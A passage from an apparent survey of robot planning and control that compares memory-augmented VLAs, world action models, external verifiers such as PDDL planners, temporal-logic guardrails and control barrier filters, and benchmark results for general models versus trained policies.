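$$\pi(a, l', m' \mid o_{t-T:t}, m, g) \approx \pi_{\text{LL}}(a \mid o_{t-K:t}, l', g)\;\; \pi_{\text{HL}}(l', m' \mid o_t, m, g)$$

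The left side is the ideal policy, which would use all $T$ past observations $o$ to choose the actions $a$. On the right, the high-level policy $\pi_{\text{HL}}$ takes the goal $g$, the current observation and a written summary $m$ of events so far, and outputs the next subtask $l'$ and an updated summary $m'$. The low-level policy $\pi_{\text{LL}}$ takes the subtask and only the last $K$ observations, and generates the actions.

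The recent observations are video frames. The model first trains on six frames taken one second apart, and the researchers later extended the span to as much as 54 seconds. An encoder combines the frames, so the main model processes no more image data than it would for a single moment. The summary covers everything older and keeps only what may still matter. For example, once three bowls are in a cabinet, it can leave out their colours. To create training examples, the researchers gave a language model the list of subtasks from each recording, with the successful ones marked, and had it write the summary.

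Torne and colleagues removed the video and the summary in turn and tested the robot on fetching everything for a recipe and cleaning a kitchen. Without the video, the robot could lose track of how long it had been scrubbing a plate and never stop. Without the summary, it had trouble keeping its place in the recipe and remembering to close doors it had opened. In shorter tests, the version of the VLA with no memory found an object hidden in one of four drawers about a quarter of the time, as guessing would, and did no better than chance at deciding whether the grinder needed another scoop of coffee.

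A complete list of past subtasks worked much worse than the summary. In most demonstrations, "pick up the bowl" appears once. A robot that keeps missing will produce the same line three or four times, and such lists are rare in the training data. MEM avoids this by leaving the summary unchanged until the bowl is in the gripper, but the summary may then omit the misses. The video includes them, which helps the robot try a different grasp, but it keeps them for a minute at most. After that, the robot could go on trying for a long time without any record to indicate that it should give up.

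Xu and colleagues added a written memory to π0.5 and found a similar benefit in simulation. In one task, the robot had to pick up a radio, press its button and put it back. A radio in the gripper looks much the same before and after the press, and π0.5 alone put it down without pressing the button. With the memory, the high-level model recorded that the button still had to be pressed. In a simulated parcel-sorting task, the memory raised the average share of completed stages from 41.7% to 63.9%. On a real robot moving a block to a plate, a task too short to need much memory, the gain was one extra success in twenty at each of three stages, which could easily be chance.

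### Choosing actions by predicting their results

World action models (WAMs) build some planning into control by predicting the scene along with the actions. *AR-WAM* (Jiang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from UniPi, which planned by generating a video from the instruction, through GR-1 and GR-2, which predicted video and actions in one sequence. Several newer models predict a compressed description of the scene, because predicting detailed pixels uses model capacity on detail that control doesn't need. DreamZero still models future video jointly with actions, according to Hu and colleagues.

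Choosing an outcome first makes the action easier to find. Ai and colleagues noticed that π0.7 trained much faster with subgoal images, because it only had to infer the movement connecting the current scene to the scene a few seconds later. A model of outcomes can also predict the result of each candidate action, so that the robot can choose the one that ends closest to the goal. A WAM that generates the future and the action together produces only one matched pair, without comparing alternatives.

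Predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. Suppose a model predicts the scene one step ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next step. Each step adds a new error of up to $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by a factor of up to $L$. After $n$ steps the error can reach

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1})$$

With an error of one millimetre per step and $L = 1.1$, the predicted position of a cup could be off by 16 millimetres after ten steps and by more than a metre after fifty. Contact can make $L$ very large for a moment, since a millimetre may be the difference between the cup staying on the shelf and falling. A model that predicts the end state directly doesn't feed its errors into later predictions, but the number of possible outcomes grows the further it looks ahead, especially with people in the room.

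In practice the predictions are short. Jiang and colleagues' model, for example, predicts only to the end of the current action chunk. This may be enough to avoid knocking over a cup, but not to predict that the cabinet will be full in five minutes, so a WAM doing a long task still needs a memory and a planner.

### The argument about data

Robot data is scarce, as supporters of general models point out, but their opponents think they can get much more of it, partly from people. Spirit AI, a Chinese company, pays about 1,000 contractors to wear sensors at home or in factories. In AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), Spirit AI's chief scientist, Gao Yang, argues that some tasks can only be learned from real interactions with objects. Simulators handle rigid objects well, for instance, but not bendable cables. Gao also says varied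 "dirty data" improved the company's models faster than clean repetitions of the same movement.

Ai and colleagues tested that last idea on laundry. They sorted their folding demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Adding worse demonstrations could hurt the model when it trained without metadata, but it kept improving with metadata because the labels let it distinguish careful folding from sloppy folding. In another experiment, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth. At least for this model, the variety and labelling of the data matter more than the amount.

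Other companies rely more heavily on recordings of people. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2 in August, a WAM pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person human video. In September, Figure released Helix 2.5, a model for its humanoid robots, and tested it in 30 homes that were not in the training data. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 智东西, reports that pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of human behaviour, raised the success rate from under 10% to 56% with everything else held constant. In one video, the robot missed an object and tried again from another angle. Folding four towels took more than five minutes.

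This large gain from human data weakens the claim that robot policies need huge numbers of robot demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the test didn't require a robot to choose a chore or combine several. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) explains that the robots did familiar chores in new homes with new objects, and that Figure trained a separate policy for each of the three chores.

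Google DeepMind's newest release is Gemini Robotics 2, from July 30, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents it as extending control to the whole body, with finer dexterity and teamwork for complex tasks. Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers on October 13. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the same routine for very different jobs: collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to collect next. Almond, which builds two-armed robots, needed four days of this before its robot could smooth the rough edges off parts used in its own assembly. That is fast for a new factory task, but the routine still requires collecting data for each job, which supporters of general models hope to avoid.

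### A correct plan, and a different action

People can read a plan written in words, and Xu and colleagues count the readable log as one of their system's advantages. But a written subtask is only an input to the part of the model that moves the arm, and two things can go wrong between them.

The policy may be unable to do what the text describes. In the radio task, the memory kept "press the button" in the plan, but the robot pressed it successfully in only 10% of runs. Xu and colleagues attribute such misses to problems like poor alignment, force or timing, which a better summary wouldn't fix. According to the stage scores, the robot put the radio down in 20% of runs, so in at least half of those it had not turned the radio on.

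The policy may also ignore the text. If the robot always did the same thing in a certain scene, a model trained on those recordings can repeat it whatever the instruction. Ai and colleagues checked for this by reversing familiar tasks. They asked the robot to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, or to move food from the microwave to the fridge when every recording showed the opposite. This is a good test of whether words control movement, because only the instruction changes. Earlier models did badly and π0.7 did much better, although it depended on subgoal images as well as text for the microwave task.

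The same caution applies to the reasoning that Gemini Robotics 1.5 writes before it acts. Sensible reasoning followed by a sensible movement doesn't show that the reasoning caused the movement. Defenders can fairly reply that the written reasoning still helps engineers find faults afterwards, and that π0.7 shows training can strengthen the link between reasoning and movement. But neither point guarantees, before the robot moves, that it will act on its reasoning.

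### An agent above, a policy below

Jiang and colleagues think that putting understanding, planning, memory and movement into one model makes failures too hard to diagnose. If the robot picks up the wrong mug, it's hard to tell whether it misunderstood the request or aimed badly. Their system, AR-WAM, leaves movement to a policy and gives everything else to a general model, which they call the agent. Instead of language, the policy receives a box drawn around the target in the camera image and a code for one skill from a fixed list, such as pick, place or hand over. A box can single out one of two identical mugs, which a phrase like "the red mug" can't do.

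The agent uses three calls: `detect` finds the target and draws a box around it, `execute` runs the policy, and `query` returns what happened. Control returns to the agent when the gripper closes or opens, when the hand has moved far enough, or when a time limit expires. The agent then receives the current image, the gripper's state and the reason control returned, and adds them to its history. If the mug has fallen, the agent draws a new box and tries again. The box also helps show whether a failure came from targeting the wrong mug or from the policy missing the right one.

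The policy has half a billion parameters, about a tenth as many as π0.7. It takes 14.1 milliseconds to run and succeeded in 85.7% of standard tasks in simulation. But like SayCan, it can use only the skills on a fixed list.

HiMe, from Ji and colleagues, also combines the two views, but it keeps written subtasks and adds a monitor. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, plans, and a VLA based on π0.5 moves the robot. A smaller vision-language model called the Sentry regularly checks recent images and calls the planner only when a subtask looks finished or no longer makes sense. The planner can add, change or delete memories, for instance when a user moves a toy to another box or says which cup is Alice's. Only the VLA needed training on robot data. Using the Sentry avoids many slow calls to GPT-4o, but if the Sentry mistakes a failed grasp for one still in progress, the planner doesn't run.

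## The case for checking every plan outside the model

A planner can treat a failed grasp as successful, and a policy can ignore the plan it has just written. A third group of researchers assumes that learned models will keep making such mistakes, so they put a check with known properties between the model and the motors. The robot moves only if the model's proposal passes. The check might be a planner that returns only plans consistent with its rules, a search for a collision-free path, or a speed limit near obstacles. Engineers can then state in advance some things the robot will not do, even though they can't predict what the model will propose. Testing alone can't give that assurance, because a thousand trials without an accident don't rule out an accident in a new kitchen.

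### Candidates and critics

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that a language model should generate candidate plans and outside critics should decide whether they are valid. Each critic tests one aspect of the plan, any objections go back into the prompt, and the model tries again. If the critics are sound, meaning that they never approve an invalid plan, every plan that leaves the loop is valid, however unreliable the model. The critics can't make the loop complete, meaning certain to find a valid plan if one exists, because the model may never propose one.

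Part of the case for outside checks was that models planned badly. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. It did even worse when the names of actions and objects were disguised, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. GPT-4 was also poor at judging its own answers. On a graph-colouring puzzle, its score fell when it criticised its own work, because it rejected correct solutions that it had happened to find.

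The claim about planning is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and conventional planners on 360 new planning problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini still solved 231 when the names in the problems were disguised. The claim about judging also needs qualifying. In *RoboVerify* (2026), a model chose among its own proposed actions using geometry computed by ordinary code, and success on a real robot rose from 20.8% to 75.0%.

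But Corrêa and colleagues still ran every plan through a validation program and threw out the ones that failed, because a language model does not guarantee valid output. Even a very good planner is sometimes wrong, so its plans need checking before the robot moves. Conventional planners also used far less computing power, typically solving a problem within seconds on one processor core, while the language models needed clusters of graphics chips.

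### A formal plan for the cup

In the best-known version of this idea, the language model doesn't plan at all. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, had GPT-4 translate a request into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for planning problems, and gave the result to a conventional planner. PDDL describes actions much as STRIPS did, by what must hold beforehand and what changes afterwards. A small domain file for the cup and the cabinet could look like this:

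```
(:action open-door
  :parameters (?c)
  :precondition (and (closed ?c) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (is-open ?c) (not (closed ?c))))

(:action pick
  :parameters (?x ?p)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?p) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (on ?x ?p))
               (not (hand-empty))))

(:action put-in
  :parameters (?x ?c)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (is-open ?c))
  :effect (and (in ?x ?c) (hand-empty)
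               (not (holding ?x))))
```

A person writes this file once for each robot. For each request, the language model writes only the problem file:

```
(:objects cup counter cabinet)
(:init (on cup counter) (closed cabinet) (hand-empty))
(:goal (in cup cabinet))
```

The planner can choose opening the door or picking up the cup as the first step. If it tries the cup first, it reaches a dead end, because the hand is full and the door is still shut. It then backs up and finds the only plan that works: open the door, pick up the cup, put it in. Many such planners are sound, meaning they return only valid plans, and complete, meaning they find a valid plan if one exists.

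The guarantee holds only for the situation described in the problem file. If the model leaves out `(hand-empty)`, no action is possible, so the planner finds no plan and the robot stays where it is. If the model writes `(is-open cabinet)` by mistake, the planner returns a valid plan that makes the robot push the cup into a closed door. Fortunately, Liu and colleagues traced most of their failures to errors in the problem file, such as a missing starting condition, that left the planner unable to find a plan.

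The tests covered 20 problems in each of seven domains. With an example in the prompt, GPT-4 alone found a correct plan for 30% of the block-stacking problems and none of the cocktail-making ones. With the planner, the figures were 90% and 100%. In a floor-painting domain, both methods failed every time. In a test with a real robot tidying a home, the planner had the robot carry a mustard bottle to the side table, put it down, throw away a soup can that was there, and then take the bottle on to the pantry. GPT-4's own plan sent the robot to the pantry first and then back for the can, a route of 31 distance units compared with the planner's 22.

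Newer models don't all gain this much. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that a pipeline of this kind raised GPT-5-mini's score from 76.6% to 91.6% on PlanBench, a set of planning problems, and also helped GPT-5.4 a great deal. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% of the problems with or without the pipeline, a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

### Whether the arm can carry out the plan

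The PDDL plan contains no coordinates, so it may include a grasp that the arm can't reach. In task and motion planning, a motion planner tests each step, and if a step fails, the system searches for different positions or a different order of steps. Engineers used to write the link between the task planner and the motion planner by hand for every domain.

In *LLM3* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo proposes both the steps of a plan and the numbers, such as where on the table to set a box down and at what angle. A motion planner then looks for a collision-free path for each step in turn. If it finds none, it reports whether the target position is out of reach or collides with a named object, and the model uses this to revise the plan. In simulation, with a basket partly beyond the arm's reach, this feedback raised success from three attempts in ten to eight in ten.

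The model was useful mainly for making good guesses. With the order of steps fixed, picking positions for four blocks at random took an average of 663 calls to the motion planner before everything fitted. Picking them with GPT-4 Turbo took 70 calls, or 53 with feedback. A strict check is more practical when most proposals are sensible.

In *Trust the PRoC3S*, Curtis, Kumar and colleagues (2024) doubted that a language model should choose a plan's numerical values at all. Their model writes a short program that leaves some values open and gives a range for each. A solver draws values from those ranges, runs each plan in a physics simulator, and tests for reach, collisions, and stable grasps and placement. In their example, the robot must put a green block in a bowl, but an orange block is on top of the green one. Every sample fails because the gripper hits the orange block. The solver reports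 the collision to the model, which writes a new program that first moves the orange block out of the way, with two more open values for where to put it.

Over ten simulated tasks, this method averaged 73% success, compared with 22% for the earlier Code as Policies approach. On a real arm, it completed 14 of 20 trials. In one of the six failures, the solver ran out of time. In the other five, the plan passed every test, but then the grasp failed or the arm hit something. Those five failures show why Curtis and colleagues don't claim soundness for their method. The plans were tested on a simulated table that differed slightly from the real one.

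### Checking conditions and rules along the way

A plan can also be right when the robot starts and wrong a minute later, say because someone has shut the cabinet. Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022), in *ProgPrompt*, had a language model write programs that test each step's preconditions just before taking it. For the cup, the relevant lines would be:

```
assert('cabinet' is 'opened')
    else: open('cabinet')
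putin('cup', 'cabinet')
```

With GPT-3, these checks raised success on simulated household tasks from 28% to 34%, but the runs varied enough that the difference could be chance. A language model read a description of the scene and decided whether each condition held, so the checks were not really independent. The researchers left the checks out on their real robot arm, citing real-world uncertainty, although a real robot needs them more than a simulated one.

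Some requirements concern the whole course of a task. The DFKI robot's instructions, for example, forbade it to place anything on a surface it had not inspected. Linear temporal logic can express such a rule exactly:

$$\neg\,\text{place(table 2)}\;\;\mathcal{W}\;\;\text{inspect(table 2)}$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not", and $\mathcal{W}$ means that the left side must hold until the right side happens, or forever if it never does. Software can compile the formula into an automaton, a small machine with a few states. Here the states are "not yet inspected", "inspected" and "rule broken". The automaton reads the plan one action at a time, and the robot doesn't carry out the plan if the automaton ends in "rule broken".

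*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this type called RoboGuard. Its designers write general rules in English, such as not harming anyone and staying out of hazardous areas. A language model that never sees the user's request applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes the formulas. Ordinary code then checks the plan against the formulas and, if the plan fails, substitutes one that complies. When a new object, such as a person, appears on the map, RoboGuard writes new formulas.

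The researchers tested the filter on a mobile robot whose planner ran on GPT-4o, using adversarial prompts meant to produce harmful behaviour. In simulation, the robot accepted unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases without the filter and 2.3% with it. The filter still allowed all ten safe tasks. Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the output always satisfies the formulas, so the remaining failures came from formulas that were missing or wrong. In some cases, the model writing the formulas had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped that model from reasoning step by step before writing the formulas, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

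Formulas are easy to get slightly wrong. The one above would stop a robot that never inspects table 2, but its automaton would not have caught the DFKI robot's mistake on the long tidying task, because that robot had inspected the table earlier and skipped only the second inspection. The correct rule requires a fresh inspection before every placement. In *As You Wish* (2026), which covers farm robots, one language model writes the mission and another writes the logic to test it, so a misinterpretation by the second model can make the test itself wrong. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* describes a partial remedy in which the formulas are tested before execution and the model rewrites faulty ones. This improved plan success within a few rounds.

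### Limits on the motor commands

Both PDDL and temporal logic treat "pick up the cup" as a single action. They have nothing to offer against an elbow that sweeps a glass off the counter on the way. For that, engineers can filter the motor commands themselves with a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows only movements that satisfy

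$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses.

Suppose $h$ is the distance from the hand to the glass minus a margin of 2 cm, and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. When the hand is 12 cm away, $h$ is 10 cm, so the gap may shrink by at most 20 cm per second. If the policy commands 30 cm per second straight at the glass, the filter cuts the speed to 20. The limit falls to 4 cm per second when the hand is 4 cm away, and to zero at 2 cm. If someone slides the glass towards the hand at 5 cm per second when the limit is 4, the hand has to back away by at least 1 cm per second. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves that a system stays on the safe side if it starts there and keeps satisfying such a condition.

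The filter should otherwise leave the policy alone. At each moment it solves a small optimisation problem, choosing the permitted command $v$ closest to the one the policy asked for, $v_{\text{nom}}$:

$$\min_v \|v - v_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(v) \ge -\alpha h$$

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter of this kind under the VLA π0.5 without retraining the model. The filter computes $h$ from depth cameras and applies the limit at points all over the arm and any object in the gripper. It runs faster than the policy, so it can react to an obstacle that appears halfway through an action chunk. In simulation, the share of runs without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%. The robot also completed more tasks, probably because hitting things often ruins the task. Filters learned from data can also reduce collisions, although collision rates in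 *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) stayed high on some tasks.

Filters have drawbacks. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 49 milliseconds per step for their filter and its object tracking, just under the limit of 50, and the filter protects only the hand. A filter can also leave the robot stuck, a problem that *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) analyzes in the general case. If the glass stands exactly between the hand and its target, the smallest permitted change to "go straight ahead" is to stop, and the hand may stay there.

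### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, pairs the complex, untrusted controller that normally runs the robot with a simple backup that engineers have verified. When a monitor detects danger, the backup takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this switch with a barrier filter, which intervenes gradually to correct the untrusted controller's commands.

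A wheeled robot driving at 1 metre per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot may cover another 0.1 metres before the brakes come on, so the monitor has to switch to the braking controller by the time a wall is 0.35 metres away. The proof involves only the brakes, the monitor and this distance, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. For this reason, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a practical complement to design-time checks while realistic learned systems cannot be fully verified.

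In the original design, the simple controller kept control permanently once it had taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to switch back. The monitor can also be too cautious. If engineers can guarantee only wet-floor braking, at half the deceleration, the monitor has to step in at 0.6 metres, and the robot may be unable to use a narrow kitchen. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a less restrictive system, which works out the safe region for current conditions while the robot runs and chooses among several backup controllers. The system kept a mobile robot safe under deliberately introduced faults, and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

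Braking works better for a robot on wheels than for an arm holding a full pan over someone's feet. Emergency stops also cause problems.

### The mislocated cup

Suppose the camera places the cup 3 cm to the left of where it really is. The PDDL fact "the cup is on the counter" is still true. The motion planner finds a clear path to the wrong spot, and the path breaks none of the temporal rules. The barrier filter doesn't protect the cup either, at least in Park and colleagues' version, because it must stop treating an object as an obstacle once the robot is supposed to grasp it. Every check passes, and the fingers knock the cup over. The main objection to this approach is that a proof covers the symbolic model and the perceived scene, which can differ from the real one.

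Park and colleagues' results show how much this matters. They ran π0.5 in simulation with an obstacle that moved for a second and a half. One filter received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. The other tracked the objects at every step. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision:

| Group of tasks | No filter | Position from the start only | Position updated at every step |
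|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.5 | 62.0 | 29.0 |
| Object | 48.5 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| Goal | 90.0 | 90.5 | 30.5 |
| Long | 82.0 | 80.5 | 34.0 |

A filter using an outdated position was no better than no filter in two of the four groups, and barely better in the long tasks, even though its mathematics was still sound. The same filter worked very well on static scenes, in one case cutting collisions from 95% to 9%.

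Supporters reply that the other two designs depend on the same cameras. A general model that gets the cup's position wrong will also send the hand to the wrong place, and it has no outside check to catch its other errors. This argument is fair against a planner that calls fixed skills, but it is weaker against a trained policy that tracks the cup throughout the grasp and may correct a small error.

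They also point out that engineers can tell from a guarantee's conditions what they need to check. Wilkinson and colleagues' result holds if the perceived outline of each obstacle contains the real one, and engineers can enlarge the outline to make sure it does. If the camera is accurate to 3 cm, adding 3 cm all round restores the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a somewhat relaxed version of the safe region. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception, with learned and safety components working together.

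Safety margins take up space, and in a crowded cabinet they may rule out safe movements. They also can't protect the cup the robot is reaching for, since the hand has to touch it. To handle the cup safely, the robot depends on feedback during the grasp and on a verifier that judges the result afterwards.

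## What happens when the designs are compared on the same tasks

Supporters of general models and supporters of trained policies disagree about whether a general model still needs a trained robot policy beneath it, which researchers can measure. HomeBody's humanoid completed two kitchen tasks without a VLA, but the test included no robot with a VLA for comparison. Since September 2026, several groups have run general models, trained policies and combinations of the two on the same tasks, mostly in simulation.

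### The RoboDojo board

RoboDojo is a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with a public leaderboard. Its five task groups cover generalisation, precision, long tasks, memory and open-ended instructions. Each entry gets a score from 0 to 100, which includes partial credit, and a success rate, which counts only finished tasks.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on the whole benchmark with no trained policy between it and the robot. At each turn, Astra received three camera images and the position of both arms, and answered with a target position for one or both hands. Ordinary software then planned the joint movements. The researchers left out functions such as "pick" and "place" because those would have done part of the task for the model. Over 50 attempts at each task, with up to 100 model calls per attempt, Astra scored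 28.97 and finished 22.5% of attempts. On September 10, that was better than all 40 trained policies on the leaderboard, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which scored 11.44. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, finished fewer than 1% of attempts through the same interface, so the motion software can't explain Astra's result.

Each side had an advantage in the comparison. Astra's prompt described each task and its scoring stages, information the trained policies never received. π0.5 is available in a version fine-tuned on RoboDojo's tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune Astra on them.

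Astra and the trained policies were often good at different tasks. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into position in 60% of attempts and solved an equation in 40%, while no trained policy reached 1% on either. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best policy did 59% of the time, and it finished only 4% of precision tasks overall. It also failed all 50 attempts at a mahjong task that one trained policy finished 90% of the time, although in one attempt it chose the correct tile to match its opponent's.

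By October 28, other entries had overtaken Astra. The table shows the percentage of attempts that each system finished, based on figures Hu and colleagues collected from the board.

| System | Type | Average | General-isation | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-3 Nano Preview | Agent + WAM | 56 | 34 | 76 | 54 | 64 | 55 |
| PyRUA-Lean | Agent | 50 | 43 | 38 | 44 | 68 | 58 |
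| WALL-OSS-1.0-lite | VLA | 35 | 38 | 29 | 32 | 56 | 20 |
| VPP2 | WAM | 32 | 30 | 35 | 37 | 56 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Agent | 22 | 31 | 4 | 8 | 39 | 31 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 7 | 8 | 6 | 15 | 5 | 2 |

GO-3 Nano Preview, which combines an agent with a WAM, leads with a score of 61.90. PyRUA-Lean, which the board lists as an agent with no trained policy, is second with 55.26. Its model writes short Python programs that check conditions and retry failed movements without calling the model again. GO-3's average completion rate is six percentage points higher, but without the precision group, PyRUA-Lean would be ahead by about two points. This suggests that trained control still matters for fine movements, and that a general model can do most other tasks on the board without it.

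Attaching a policy to an agent doesn't guarantee the benefit. WorldScape-R²SI is also an agent with a WAM, but it finishes only 15.5% of precision attempts, less than half PyRUA-Lean's rate. PhysicalRSI, an agent with a VLA, finishes fewer attempts overall than WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, a VLA on its own. The systems also differ in their training, observations and software support, so the difference between two rows doesn't measure the effect of the policy alone.

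### The same model with and without a policy

To measure what a policy adds, researchers have to keep the general model the same. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) does this by testing Astra alone and with π0.5. In the combined system, π0.5 proposes a sequence of 50 commands. Astra reviews it, then either lets the robot carry out the first few commands or substitutes a short correction.

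On ten RoboDojo tasks with 50 matched starts, Astra and π0.5 together finished 24 attempts, and Astra alone finished 13. π0.5's published results, adjusted to the same mix of tasks, come to about 16%, or eight attempts in 50. The combination did much better than Astra alone at folding clothes and building a tower, but worse at sorting objects. About 86% of the commands in the combined runs came from π0.5, so Astra helped a good deal by intervening occasionally.

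The team then ran all three systems on 15 household tasks from the simulator RoboCasa365, five times each, from identical starting states. π0.5 had trained on only some of the tasks. The table gives the number of successes.

| Tasks | Attempts | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills in π0.5's training | 25 | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| Multi-step tasks in π0.5's training | 25 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
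| Multi-step tasks new to π0.5 | 25 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| All | 75 | 17 | 25 | 29 |

Overall, the combination's lead over Astra alone is too small to distinguish from chance. The two had different outcomes on 22 starts, with the combination succeeding on 13 of them and Astra alone on nine. A fair coin tossed 22 times would split at least that unevenly 52% of the time.

The policy helped on both groups of familiar tasks, but on the new ones success fell from 56% to 36%, a difference of only five attempts. Even if the two systems disagreed on only those five starts, chance would produce such a one-sided result one time in sixteen. The two setups also handled long histories differently and had different rules about when Astra must look again, so π0.5 may not be the whole cause.

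Still, adding π0.5 could plausibly lower the success rate on unfamiliar tasks. π0.5 alone finished only one of those 25 attempts, so Astra was reviewing proposals from a policy that could hardly do the tasks. The result was similar on RoboLab, a set of ten tasks for which π0.5 had no specific training, mostly picking up and placing objects with one arm. Astra alone finished 49 of 50 attempts, π0.5 alone finished 18, and the two together finished 46. A policy seems to help when its training fits the task, but otherwise it seems to add nothing and may make results worse.

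Adding a general model can also make the policy fail at tasks it sometimes completes alone. When setting up a mug for coffee, π0.5 alone succeeded in three of five attempts, while both systems with Astra failed all five. In the lettuce-washing task, π0.5 alone succeeded twice and the other systems never did. Astra noticed some of its mistakes but could not correct them.

The case for a trained policy is strongest for robot hands with several fingers. The Galbot Team fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of each of ten simulated hand tasks, such as hanging up a mug. On a scale that gives partial credit, Astra alone averaged 16.6, π0.5 alone 44.2, and the two together 61.6. Astra's corrections made up only 12% of the steps in the combined runs.

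In another test, the hand already held a cylinder and had to keep turning it. A controller trained by reinforcement learning for that one task kept the cylinder close to the target angle 77% of the time, while Astra did so 0.5% of the time. Turning the cylinder requires some fingers to let go and move while others support it. Astra usually kept hold of the cylinder but barely turned it.

Navigation gave the opposite result. When the robot had to follow written directions through a building, Astra reached the goal in 46 of 50 attempts on one dataset, while the best trained navigation policies reached it in 36. The difficult part was interpreting the directions and recognising landmarks. Astra only had to choose among short forward steps and turns, which the simulator carried out.

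Adding a policy can also reduce the amount of computing needed. On the RoboDojo tasks, Astra alone used about 23 million tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes) per attempt, while Astra combined with π0.5 used about 12.5 million. That is still a lot for one tidying task, because Astra has to review π0.5's proposals even when it changes nothing.

### Planning skill and manipulation skill

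*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general models on the Embodied Agent Arena, a collection of 1,000 cases drawn mostly from 32 existing sources. Some cases are questions about images, 157 are planning tasks, and 182 are manipulation tasks scored as success or failure. The models used the actions and helper functions that each source provided.

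Astra finished the most planning tasks (80.3%, against 48.4% for Claude Opus 5.5), but Opus finished the most manipulation tasks (47.8%, against 41.8% for Astra). Scores on questions about images were even worse than planning scores at predicting success in manipulation. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max nearly matched Astra on questions about spatial relations (68.9% against 69.4%) but finished only 9.3% of the manipulation tasks.

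Opus leads in manipulation by only 11 tasks, and each model attempted each task once. Hu and colleagues note that Gemini 4 Argon comes out ahead of Opus if each of the 13 manipulation sources counts equally. The evidence that planning and manipulation differ is stronger, since Astra finished 50 more planning tasks than Opus but lost that advantage when the robot had to handle objects.

The records of individual runs help explain why. Models often completed the first part of a task and then lost hold of the object, aimed at a fixture's outer edge instead of its basin, or stopped too early. Fixing a crashed program got it running again, but the object might still be in the wrong place. A better high-level plan wouldn't have prevented most of these failures, though better use of feedback might have.

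*RobotWorld* covers a wider range of robots, with 84 simulated tasks in manipulation, walking and balance, driving and flying. Astra finished 16 tasks, Opus 5.5 finished 13, and the other three models finished four in total. Astra did better at manipulation, especially with robots that could also move around, where it finished four of 20 tasks and Opus finished none. Opus finished three of the four flying tasks and Astra finished one. Some groups have so few tasks that one lucky success would noticeably change the results.

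These results are much worse than Astra's 80% on planning in the Arena, partly because *RobotWorld*'s models usually had to command the robot directly and complete whole tasks within fixed limits. At list prices, the whole test cost about $9,900 for Astra and $2,900 for Opus, or roughly $620 and $224 per completed task.

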